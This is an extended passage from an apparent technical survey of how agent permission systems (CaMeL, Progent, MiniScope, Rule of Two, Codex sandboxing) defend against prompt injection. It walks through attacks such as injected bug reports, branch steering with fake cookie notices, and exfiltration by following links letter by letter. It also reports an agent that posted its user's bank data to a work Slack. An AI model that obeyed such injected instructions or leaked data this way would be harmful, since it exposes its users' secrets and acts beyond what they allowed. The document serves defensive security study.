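Suppose the bug report tells the agent to email the password file to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow this instruction, but it can only return text, and no line of the program opens the password file or emails a stranger. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity, meaning that the planner fixes which calls can run, in what order and under which conditions, before any model reads the report.

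The stranger can still influence the values that pass through the program. The summary might describe a serious bug to Ana as harmless. If the developer had asked for a reply to whoever reported the bug, the program would take the address from the report, so the stranger could choose it. A policy could use the labels to block mail to an address from an untrusted file, or to require the developer's approval first. Someone has to write that policy, and a strict one would also block a reply that the developer wanted.

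CaMeL deals well with the problem of a model that holds two tokens, because the model that reads the stranger's text has no access to email, and the software that can send email follows a program written beforehand.

This design makes it hard for CaMeL to handle a task whose steps appear only in the material it reads. If a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice, the planner has to write the program without access to the list. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation. A related system, Fides, calls the planner again after every step but hides the tools' outputs from it, so Fides has much the same difficulty.

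AgentDojo suits CaMeL fairly well. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 52 lines. Most branches in these programs depended on values the program already had, so the planner could list the possible cases in advance.

### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and checks each tool call just before it runs. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. These conditions can include comparisons, lists of accepted values and text patterns. A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else.

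In Progent's notation, a policy that let the developer's agent read the project folder but not send mail could look like this:

```
allow  read_file   when { path match "^/home/dev/project/.*" }
forbid send_email  when { true }
```

Progent allows the agent to open the bug report because the path fits the pattern. When the injection leads the agent to send the passwords to a stranger, the second rule blocks the message, as it blocks mail to any recipient. Progent also blocks any tool call without a matching rule, so mail would fail even without the second rule. But Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, so the second rule would still block mail if someone later added a rule that allowed it.

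The sample would allow the path `/home/dev/project/../.ssh/id_ed25519` because it begins with the right folder, even though the two dots lead back out of that folder to the SSH key. A better condition would also reject paths that contain two dots. CapScope avoids the problem by working out a path's real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. With a Capsicum descriptor, the program cannot reach files outside the folder by naming them.

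Users would rarely write such rules for each task, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers more information. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so once the agent has read it, the model proposes adding the tools for those tasks.

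An injection could try to widen the policy in the same way. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can determine whether any possible call satisfies a set of conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows any call that the old one did not, someone has to approve the change, even if the new policy also removes permissions. Progent can therefore attempt tasks like Alice's to-do list, which CaMeL handles badly, but it relies on the approver to tell a useful expansion from a hostile one.

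Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and reported that the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with utility intact. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, it fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rate is therefore evidence about the policies the model wrote, but gives little indication of how much requiring approval helps. A frozen initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. Three attacks aimed at the updating process raised the success rate only slightly.

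Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao later ran Progent's released software on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, and found a much higher cost.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.63% | About 81% | 73.61% |
| AGENTCAP | 5.09% | 78.35% | 74.88% |
| Progent | About the same as AGENTCAP | 68.04% | 59.64% |

According to the later study, Progent's model often limited arguments to values it had anticipated from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. The researchers were comparing Progent with their own system, whose policies they had written by hand for the benchmark. They also restored two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded, which try to make the agent prefer a particular hotel. That may explain part of the difference in attack success, but not the tasks lost when there was no attack.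 It seems safer to expect Progent to reduce an agent's usefulness somewhat.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could cause an update that relaxes those policies. The solver detects such an update, but a careless approver can still accept it. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP tools, but it then doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent may include the file tool and the shell.

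### How MiniScope derives narrow scopes

Progent restricts individual calls, whereas MiniScope works with the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, wanted to find the smallest permission for a task without asking a language model to judge it. MiniScope works as follows:

1. It reads a service's documentation to find which scopes authorize each operation.
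2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope authorizes everything that another does and more, it counts as the broader of the two.
3. The agent submits the calls it plans to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers those calls.
5. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow each one once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
6. MiniScope intercepts every call. If the granted scopes cover the call, it attaches the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

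For the solver, each scope v has a variable x that equals 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope authorizes each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it authorizes. Suppose an agent needs to read and send mail. If one scope covers 20 reading operations, another covers a single sending operation, and a third covers 50 operations including both, MiniScope selects the two narrow scopes at a cost of 21.

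When the developer asks for a summary of the bugs in the project folder, the plan contains no mail operations, so MiniScope requests no access to the mailbox. If the stranger's bug report then causes the agent to try to send an email, the developer sees an unexpected request for permission to send. But if the developer chose "Always allow" for sending on an earlier task, the email goes out without a request. MiniScope does not check the recipient. Zhu and colleagues state that its guarantees do not cover attacks within a granted scope.

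MiniScope's measure of breadth can also mislead. Google Calendar has separate scopes for reading public events and reading events on calendars the user owns. Both authorize the same operations, so MiniScope puts them at the same place in its hierarchy and ignores the difference between public and private data. A permission should specify the data it covers as well as the operations it allows.

In a related criticism, Xu notes that MiniScope's solver returns one answer and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether others are equally good. In the BigQuery case described earlier, a rule that counts operations would favour the smaller grant over the read-only one, even though the smaller grant allows changes to data. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another way of scoring permissions, so a developer who worries more about changes could penalise write access heavily.

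The evaluation used ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack, with requests written by a language model. The applications offered between 32 and 247 operations each, compared with 11 to 28 tools in each of AgentDojo's settings. When asked to choose the smallest permissions, proprietary language models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope identified six existing connectors with more access than they needed, and it added only 1–7% to running time.

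Zhu and colleagues did not report an attack success rate, so nobody can compare MiniScope's protection directly with Progent's. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of interactions required confirmation, depending on the kind of user.

### Which of these are capability systems

In a strict capability system, a program can reach an object only by holding a token that both names the object and grants permission to use it. Few systems for agents work this way.

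| System | What carries the permission | Capability system in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A file descriptor that the program holds | Yes |
| AGENTCAP | A signed token that a policy engine issues for a request | Partly |
| CapScope | A list for each agent, which software checks | No, a policy filter |
| CaMeL | A fixed program, labels on values and a policy | No, a control on the flow of data |
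| Progent | Rules on tool names and arguments | No, a policy filter |
| MiniScope | The scopes granted for a session | No, a policy filter |

AGENTCAP comes closest to an object-capability system. Its tokens are unforgeable, and the gateway rejects calls without them. But the model still requests a tool by name, and the engine decides each time whether that agent may have a token, much as an access-control list would. *Authority Is Not a String* states that CapScope checks named resources against a table and is not an object-capability system. CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for labels on data, which restrict what the interpreter may do with a value but don't grant the right to use a tool. AC4A is also a policy filter, because it compares named resources with a list of grants.

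Some researchers use "capability" to mean a tool that the agent can see. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted source has authorized them. An agent that only has to summarize an email would not see a tool for sending one. In tests with seven models on the researchers' own benchmark, this stopped injected calls to the hidden tools. It doesn't prevent calls with wrong arguments or other misuse once a tool is visible, and it fails if an injection can forge the authorization. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found a similar gap. The frameworks control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't authorize each call.

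A filter can protect the developer as effectively as a capability system does if it covers every route and interprets every name correctly. The path with two dots shows how easily a filter can misinterpret a name. Capabilities remove that source of error, but they require tools that accept tokens instead of names, and most existing services and command-line programs don't.

### Agents that work through the screen

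All the agent systems in the table depend on calls with a clear meaning. A call to `send_email` includes the recipient and the text, so a rule can check both. A click doesn't specify its effect. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not yet support graphical interfaces, and MiniScope has no operation to look up for a click. AC4A can handle clicks on web pages only because someone has described each page's buttons in advance.

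CaMeL is also difficult to use with screen-driven agents, which normally choose each action from screenshots, because its planner must not receive them. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write a long program that covers anticipated situations. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, then follows a prewritten branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

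They tested the design, without CaMeL's labels and policies, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks without the isolation. With it, the system completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The headline result, that the design retains up to 57% of performance, is based on five attempts and assumes that something can recognize the successful one. UI-TARS, a small open model, lost much less. It had completed 60 of the 339 automatically checked tasks without isolation, and with isolation it completed 51 on the first attempt. The quality of the planner mattered most, so newer models would probably do better.

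Isolation stopped injections from adding new actions, but Foerster and colleagues found another attack, which they call branch steering. Many plans include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported the fake notice's position, and the interpreter clicked there, which took the agent to a website the attacker controlled. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught some of these advertisements but missed others that used a different format. A second model that checked the first had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks.

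## Permissions that are harmless apart and harmful together

Most of the systems described so far check one action at a time, so they can approve every step of a harmful sequence. The agent with one token for reading the project folder and another for sending email could leak the password file this way. AC4A has the same weakness. If the developer let the agent reply to people who report bugs, AC4A would approve reading the file and then approve a reply containing it.

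The second check fails because it compares the requested action only with the developer's grants, regardless of what the agent read earlier. The result would be the same for a reply that said only "thank you". The harm comes from combining a grant that brings private data into the context with another that can send it out. CaMeL's labels can catch this, but most agents keep everything they have read in one unlabelled context.

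### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data to an attacker. One tool can supply all three. For example, an email connector that can read and send messages gives the agent access to private messages, exposes it to text from any stranger, and lets it send data out.

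Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks. The makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But a user who connects tools from several makers can create a new combination that none of those fixes covers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

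- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context should work under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Its designer could stop the attack by letting it process only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Keeping it away from private data would make it not very useful, though, because it couldn't access the user's email.

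The two ideas differ mainly in the third property. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't describe an injection that makes an agent delete customer records. Meta's rule covers any change of state. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but later added an objection to the same piece that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe. That combination can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's text could lead an agent to change a folder that is copied to the company's website every night, defacing the site.

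### Eight combinations on the developer's laptop

The table applies the three properties to the developer's grants. The Rule of Two allows every row except the last without supervision.

| Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Outward action | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Read access to public documentation that the developer wrote | A wrong answer |
| Yes | No | No | Read access to the bug report alone | A misleading summary |
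| No | Yes | No | Read access to the password file alone | The passwords reach the company that runs the model |
| No | No | Yes | Permission to send email, without access to files or the mailbox | A mistaken message in the developer's name |
| Yes | Yes | No | Read access to the whole project folder | A misleading summary, with the passwords in the context |
| Yes | No | Yes | A clean browser on public websites | A hostile page makes the agent submit a form |
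| No | Yes | Yes | Read access to the password file and permission to send email | The agent sends the passwords to someone by mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Read access to the whole folder and permission to send email, or a signed-in browser alone | A stranger obtains the passwords or private mail |

Permission to read the project folder already has two of the three properties, because the folder contains both a stranger's text and the passwords. Any tool that can send data out adds the third, even a browser that seems safe because it has no logins. A signed-in browser has all three on its own, because it shows the agent strangers' pages and the developer's mail, and can submit forms on both.

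Read strictly, the third property would cover much ordinary work. Editing a source file changes state, so a coding agent that reads strangers' bug reports and works in a folder containing passwords would need supervision for every edit. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this in their worked example by counting only writes to public repositories as outward actions. That seems sensible, but the protection then depends on someone's judgment about which actions let data out.

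### Ways out that don't look like sending

It is easy to misjudge which permissions are safe to combine. Willison's notes from 2026, collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describe a flaw in the tool that Anthropic's Claude used to fetch web pages. Anthropic had tried to limit the tool to addresses entered by the user or returned by a search, to stop injected instructions from making Claude put private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened.

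Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name to the website's server. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations. Anthropic has since stopped the tool Claude used from following such links.

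Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, presumably because this seemed harmless. But the message could include images stored on outside servers. When the user opened it, the request for an image could send an attacker a working download link for the user's files. A rule that checked only the recipient would have allowed the message.

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making an agent far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests regardless of the model's output. A prompt injection can still distort the answer the user receives.

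### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

A limit on combinations needs a component that remembers what the agent has had access to. Parkinson and colleagues give this job to the software that issues the agent's credentials. Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, the issuer works with three limits:

- The **baseline** is what the agent may do at all times.
- The **envelope** is the most it may be allowed to do without a change of policy by its owner.
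- The **ceiling** is a list of combinations that no session may have, set by the organization's security staff.

The ceiling can include the Rule of Two. It can also forbid a single action outright, such as deleting a repository.

When the agent asks for more than its baseline, the issuer checks the envelope and the ceiling. If the request passes, the issuer charges for the access by the minute from a budget that refills over time. The charge rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, according to the multiplier

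s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session would have. With one of the Rule of Two's three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three the price would be infinite, but the issuer never gets that far, because the ceiling has already ruled the request out. A large budget therefore cannot buy a forbidden combination.

The properties stay with the session after the access that caused them ends, because withdrawing access to a file does not remove its text from the agent's context. A session ends only when the software discards that context. The agent cannot clear its record by asking for a new session, and any helper agents it starts inherit the properties.

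### A session that has read the password file

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix a failing database test. The agent's baseline lets it read bug reports, and its envelope also includes the password file and the mail connector. The Rule of Two sets the ceiling on its permissions.

| Event | Access afterwards | Session's properties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Bug reports | Untrusted input |
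| The agent asks to read the password file, and the issuer agrees | Bug reports and password file | Untrusted input, sensitive data |
| The access to the password file expires | Bug reports | Untrusted input, sensitive data |
| The agent asks to send email, and the issuer refuses | Bug reports | Untrusted input, sensitive data |

A check of only the agent's current access would have allowed the email, because the agent could no longer open the password file. But the passwords would still have been in its context, so it could have included them in the message.

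This method is cruder than CaMeL's labels. The issuer would also refuse a message telling Ana that the test now passes. It would refuse even if the agent had never opened the file, because the session acquires a property as soon as the agent receives access.

Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack on a similar session, using illustrative figures. An agent summarizing public bug reports encounters an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute, and the repeated requests raise the price from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The issuer refuses the agent's attempt to publish the code through a pull request.

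The agent's budget does not cover a ninth repository. Its owner receives a single request for 22 repositories, which looks odd during a bug summary. The budget then runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. Fifteen minutes later, the agent tries again to publish, but the issuer refuses because the session still has the sensitive-data property. In this simulation, the ceiling prevented the theft, while the budget limited how much private code the agent could read.

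Meta's version is more flexible about order. An agent can start on the open internet and then move to internal systems in the same session, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Parkinson and colleagues' rule would forbid this, because the outward-action property persists too. This is probably stricter than necessary, since an agent that can no longer send anything can't leak what it reads next, unless something it set up earlier, such as a background program with a network connection, is still running.

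The guarantee holds only if everything the agent can do goes through the issuer and every property is labeled correctly. A shell that can use the developer's existing logins would break the first condition, and a tool like Claude's page fetcher could easily break the second. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that the agent's memory disappears with the session. If the agent saved the passwords in notes that a later session could read, that session would start with the passwords but without the sensitive-data property.

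### Permissions spread over several agents

Dividing work between agents can hide a dangerous combination of permissions. Suppose one agent reads the project folder and writes a summary to a shared file, and another reads that file and sends email. Neither agent could leak the folder's passwords alone, so someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately may find nothing wrong. Parkinson and colleagues' rule would cover the pair if one agent had started the other, but it cannot track data that passes to an unrelated agent.

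*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way for companies to look for such combinations before the agents run. Companies draw a graph of which agents could influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count as influence in both directions, because even a reply to a delegated task can contain an injection.

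A large company would have a great many such links, so the graph keeps only those that connect distant parts of the business. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree and defines the distance between two of them as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering are both part of operations, which is one level below the top. If F is 1.75, the distance between a sensitive resource in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two resources in the same finance team are about 0.014 apart.

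When two agents share a resource, the strength of the link between them is the greatest distance between anything the influencing agent can write and anything the other can read. The graph includes only links that meet a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it and the agents it can influence, directly or through others, are allowed to do. If the link between the developer's two agents meets the threshold, the folder-reading agent's effective autonomy includes sending email.

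The method also looks for agents that can influence decisions about their own access. Parisel uses the term "decision manipulation" for cases where one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. A model that reviews another agent's actions is in a similar position whenever it relies on text that agent wrote.

Parisel presents a worked example but no experiments. The graph shows where influence is possible, so it may flag many arrangements in which nothing harmful would happen. The distance also ignores the type of action, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero, although other parts of the method can treat them differently. Someone also has to describe the company's resources and approval rules correctly before the method can find anything.

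An incident reported in October 2026 involved a much smaller group of agents. Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, used Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agent posted Mac's personal bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending, under his own name, in a Slack channel for his company's executives. When Mac complained, the agent accepted the blame and offered to delete the post.

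Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that the leak came after agents had shared one cloud computer. If one agent left the financial report there and another picked it up, this was the kind of link Parisel's graph is meant to find.

Neither account mentions an attacker. Access to a bank account and a work Slack was apparently enough to cause harm, without any hostile text. The Rule of Two would have allowed that combination, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling could forbid it by ruling out personal bank data and the work Slack in the same session. But someone would have had to anticipate that combination, and the restriction would have had to cover every agent on the shared computer.

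### Tasks that need all three properties

One objection to these limits is that useful work often needs all three properties. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background tasks where stopping for human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

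Some tasks combine sensitive data, a stranger's text and a way to send messages only because of how the user arranged the files. To email Ana a summary of a bug, the agent needs the stranger's text and a way to send the email, but it doesn't need the passwords in the same folder. Moving them elsewhere would remove the sensitive data, unless the code is also confidential. In related advice, Willison recommends tying any credentials that coding agents can see to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

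For tasks that need all three, a person can approve the last step. The agent reads and drafts freely, and the user checks the finished message and its recipient before it is sent, without having to judge every file the agent opens. Approval can also be limited to unfamiliar destinations, as in the version of Email-Bot that sends freely to trusted recipients. Chrome similarly separates websites that its agent may only read from those where it may also act.

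Human approval rarely stopped dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid developers, published by Anthropic and described by Willison. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, which decides on actions in the user's place, would have blocked 89% of the commands. People might pay more attention to a single check on an outgoing email than to one prompt among many, but the study didn't test that.

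The wording of the request probably matters too. Parkinson and colleagues recommend writing it from facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the session's properties, because an injection may control the agent's explanation. A request to send email could then include a warning to the developer that the session had access to the password file.

A more ambitious reply is that the newest models resist injections well enough to make the limits unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this resistance, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is much better evidence than Meta had when it published its rule in 2025. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can invent others. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package whose setup instructions look like an ordinary step before running tests.

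Earlier defences also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that Willison summarizes, examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It therefore seems too early to drop the limits for a mailbox or a bank account.

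Starting a fresh session avoids the approval prompt if the task can be split into separate steps. The developer could have one session fix the database test, discard its context, and ask a new session to tell Ana that the test passes. The new session only needs to be able to send the message, since the developer supplies its content.

A bug summary is harder to split between sessions, because the new session needs text from the old one. Text written by the agent may contain the stranger's instructions or the passwords. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a new session achieves little if it immediately acquires the same properties as the old one. They suggest a trusted step that cleans the material before handing it over. For bug reports, this could be a form that accepts only a bug number and a severity from one to five. That would keep out the injection and the passwords, but Ana would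 learn much less about the bug.

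## How current products divide files, browsers and accounts

Most people who use an agent rely on the settings its maker provides, since systems like AC4A and CaMeL are research systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have separate settings for files, websites or connected accounts. The operating system enforces some of these settings, while others depend on the application or the model. The settings change often, and many of the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that describe them are undated.

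### Codex: files and commands

Codex has two controls over local work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (undated). The sandbox mode determines what commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask before going further. There are three sandbox modes:

- **Read-only** lets Codex read files and answer questions. It needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network.
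- **Workspace-write** also lets it edit files and run commands in the workspace, meaning the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Commands have no network access unless the user turns it on.
- **Danger-full-access** removes the sandbox.

For folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, Codex recommends workspace-write access, with approval for anything beyond it. For other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo.

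The operating system enforces the sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. Its limits therefore also apply to any program a command starts, such as a test.

The workspace-write mode restricts changes more than it restricts reading. OpenAI's *Permissions*, also undated, gives separate instructions for stopping commands from reading the rest of the disk. Without this setup, a command could apparently read the developer's SSH key.

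The recipe uses permission profiles, a newer system that is still in beta. A profile can allow a folder and deny particular files inside it, which AC4A could not do. If the project's passwords are in a file called `.env`, the developer could use this one:

```
default_permissions = "project-edit"

[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
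glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

This keeps the normal workspace rules but denies commands access to the SSH folder and to any project file whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the depth setting limits how many folder levels it searches. A password file below that depth may stay readable. Under this rule, any test that needs the database password will fail.

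If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex follows that setting and ignores the entire default profile, unless an administrator has required profiles.

Even in a writable workspace, Codex keeps a few folders read-only. These include `.git`, which can contain scripts that run automatically, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own settings. But the agent can still change many other files that people run later, such as build scripts. OpenAI warns that these changes can take effect outside the sandbox when another tool or user runs the script. If the developer runs an altered script from an ordinary terminal, the script can use the developer's SSH key and the network, even if the agent was not allowed to use either.

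Codex's cloud version runs in two phases to keep secrets away from the agent. The setup phase can use the network and the project's secrets to install what the code needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

Users can send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of answering them themselves. The model reviews only actions that already need approval, and if it fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a page in Chinese about the desktop app, explains that changing the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. Users can, however, set rules that let certain commands run outside it. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command that begins with "python". Since a Python program can read, change or send almost anything its user can, such a rule removes most of the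 sandbox's protection.

Profiles cover only the commands that Codex runs in its local sandbox. Connectors, MCP servers, browsers and screen control have their own settings. Permission to edit the project folder therefore doesn't give access to the mailbox. Likewise, blocking commands from reading the SSH key doesn't by itself stop an agent that controls the screen from opening the key in a text editor.

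### Codex: websites and the signed-in browser

Codex is now a separate view in the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists three plugins for working outside the chat: Computer for desktop apps, Browser for the built-in browser, and Chrome for the user's regular browser. Each has its own list of approved apps or websites.

According to OpenAI, Codex can switch by itself from the clean browser to the user's signed-in Chrome when a task seems to need a login. The main check is then that Codex asks the user about each new website host, such as example.com. The user can allow the host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline.

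This permission specifies a data source but not which types of action are allowed. If the developer allows Gmail's host so that the agent can look for a receipt, the same approval covers the pages for writing and deleting mail. Allowing GitHub's host covers every repository the developer can open there.

OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sending messages, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sharing personal information as actions that require confirmation. ChatGPT is supposed to ask immediately before it shares sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website. OpenAI also says that a website's instructions cannot authorize these actions, which is the rule Hossen's gate enforced at the service. OpenAI doesn't specify which component detects that a click is about to send a message. Fixed rules can't easily detect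 this on an ordinary web page, so the confirmation probably depends at least partly on a model.

Site tools, which are operations that a website offers directly to agents through a proposed standard called WebMCP, may make detection easier. The built-in browser shows whether each tool can read information or make changes, and ChatGPT reviews the tool and the data it would receive before every call. Few of these advantages apply to websites without site tools.

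The permissions Chrome may ask the user to accept when installing the extension are much broader than any of these approvals. The table compares those permissions with the checks OpenAI describes.

| What Chrome lets the extension do | What Codex asks afterwards |
|---|---|
| Read and change data on all websites | Asks about each new host |
| Read and change browsing history on all signed-in devices | Asks each time it wants to use history, with no option to always allow |
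| Manage downloads | Asks before downloading or uploading files |
| Read and change bookmarks | No separate question described |
| Use the page debugger | No separate question described |
| Communicate with other programs on the computer | No separate question described |

The row on downloads comes from the Chrome Web Store listing for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* extension, which was updated on December 2, 2026. This extension appears to replace the Codex one.

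The developer accepted access to all websites, so Chrome would not stop the extension from opening the developer's bank without permission. OpenAI's software has to ask the developer first. A user can turn off this prompt with a setting called "always allow browser content", which OpenAI labels an elevated risk. Chrome can block uploads of local files, however, at least in the Codex extension, because the user first has to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" in Chrome's own settings.

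The newer extension also brings the user's plugins, conversation history and, if connected, local files into a chat beside the web page. The user may have had to grant access to each separately, but the chat can then have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

### Connected accounts in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI divides permissions for connectors by action. Its undated help page on app permissions lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. A user can choose a different setting for each connected account, such as always asking for work email and allowing reads for a personal calendar. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "allow all actions", although that setting may be available for a single app or account.

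Some connectors copy data into an index in advance. In managed workspaces, controls on an app's direct actions don't necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from that copy, so an administrator who turns off live reading may leave older data available.

Codex can also ask for approval based on a tool's declared side effects. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, July 24, 2026) describes a setting that lets connectors read freely but requires approval for writes. A tool's maker labels it with hints such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. Codex always asks for approval before using a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

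That rule handles contradictory labels sensibly, but it can't correct a false label. A tool labelled read-only could delete records if its maker made a mistake or was hostile. Even an accurately labelled tool can disclose information. Vaughan's example is a tool that searches an issue tracker and is labelled read-only because it changes nothing. If an injection put the developer's password into the search terms, the tracker's owner would receive the password.

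The service's own limits still apply. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, an app's calls inherit the provider's permissions whether the app runs from ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's APIs.

### The developer's laptop under Codex

Suppose the developer opens the project folder in Codex with the recommended settings. The mailbox is set to "allow reading", and the Chrome extension is installed but has no approved websites. In the bug report, the stranger tells the agent to send the passwords and the SSH key to an outside address.

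Codex can probably read both unless the developer has denied them in a profile. A command to upload them fails because the network is off, and Codex has to ask before running it with network access. If the agent tries the mail connector, ChatGPT shows an approval card that describes the proposed action. If it tries webmail in Chrome, Codex asks whether it may use Gmail's host. All three routes require the developer's approval, so the protection depends on the developer noticing that a bug summary needs none of them.

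If the developer once chose "always allow" for Gmail, the prompt about the host no longer appears, and only the confirmation before sending a message remains. The sandbox has no effect on this route because it doesn't cover the browser. "Always allow" also lets the agent read any sign-in codes in the mailbox without asking.

If the developer turns on network access for commands, whether an upload succeeds depends on the list of allowed destinations. A profile that allows only GitHub would block an upload to the stranger's server. But GitHub hosts the stranger's repositories, as well as the public ones where screenshots were leaked in the PixelLeak cases. OpenAI notes that domain rules don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

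### Claude Cowork and screen control

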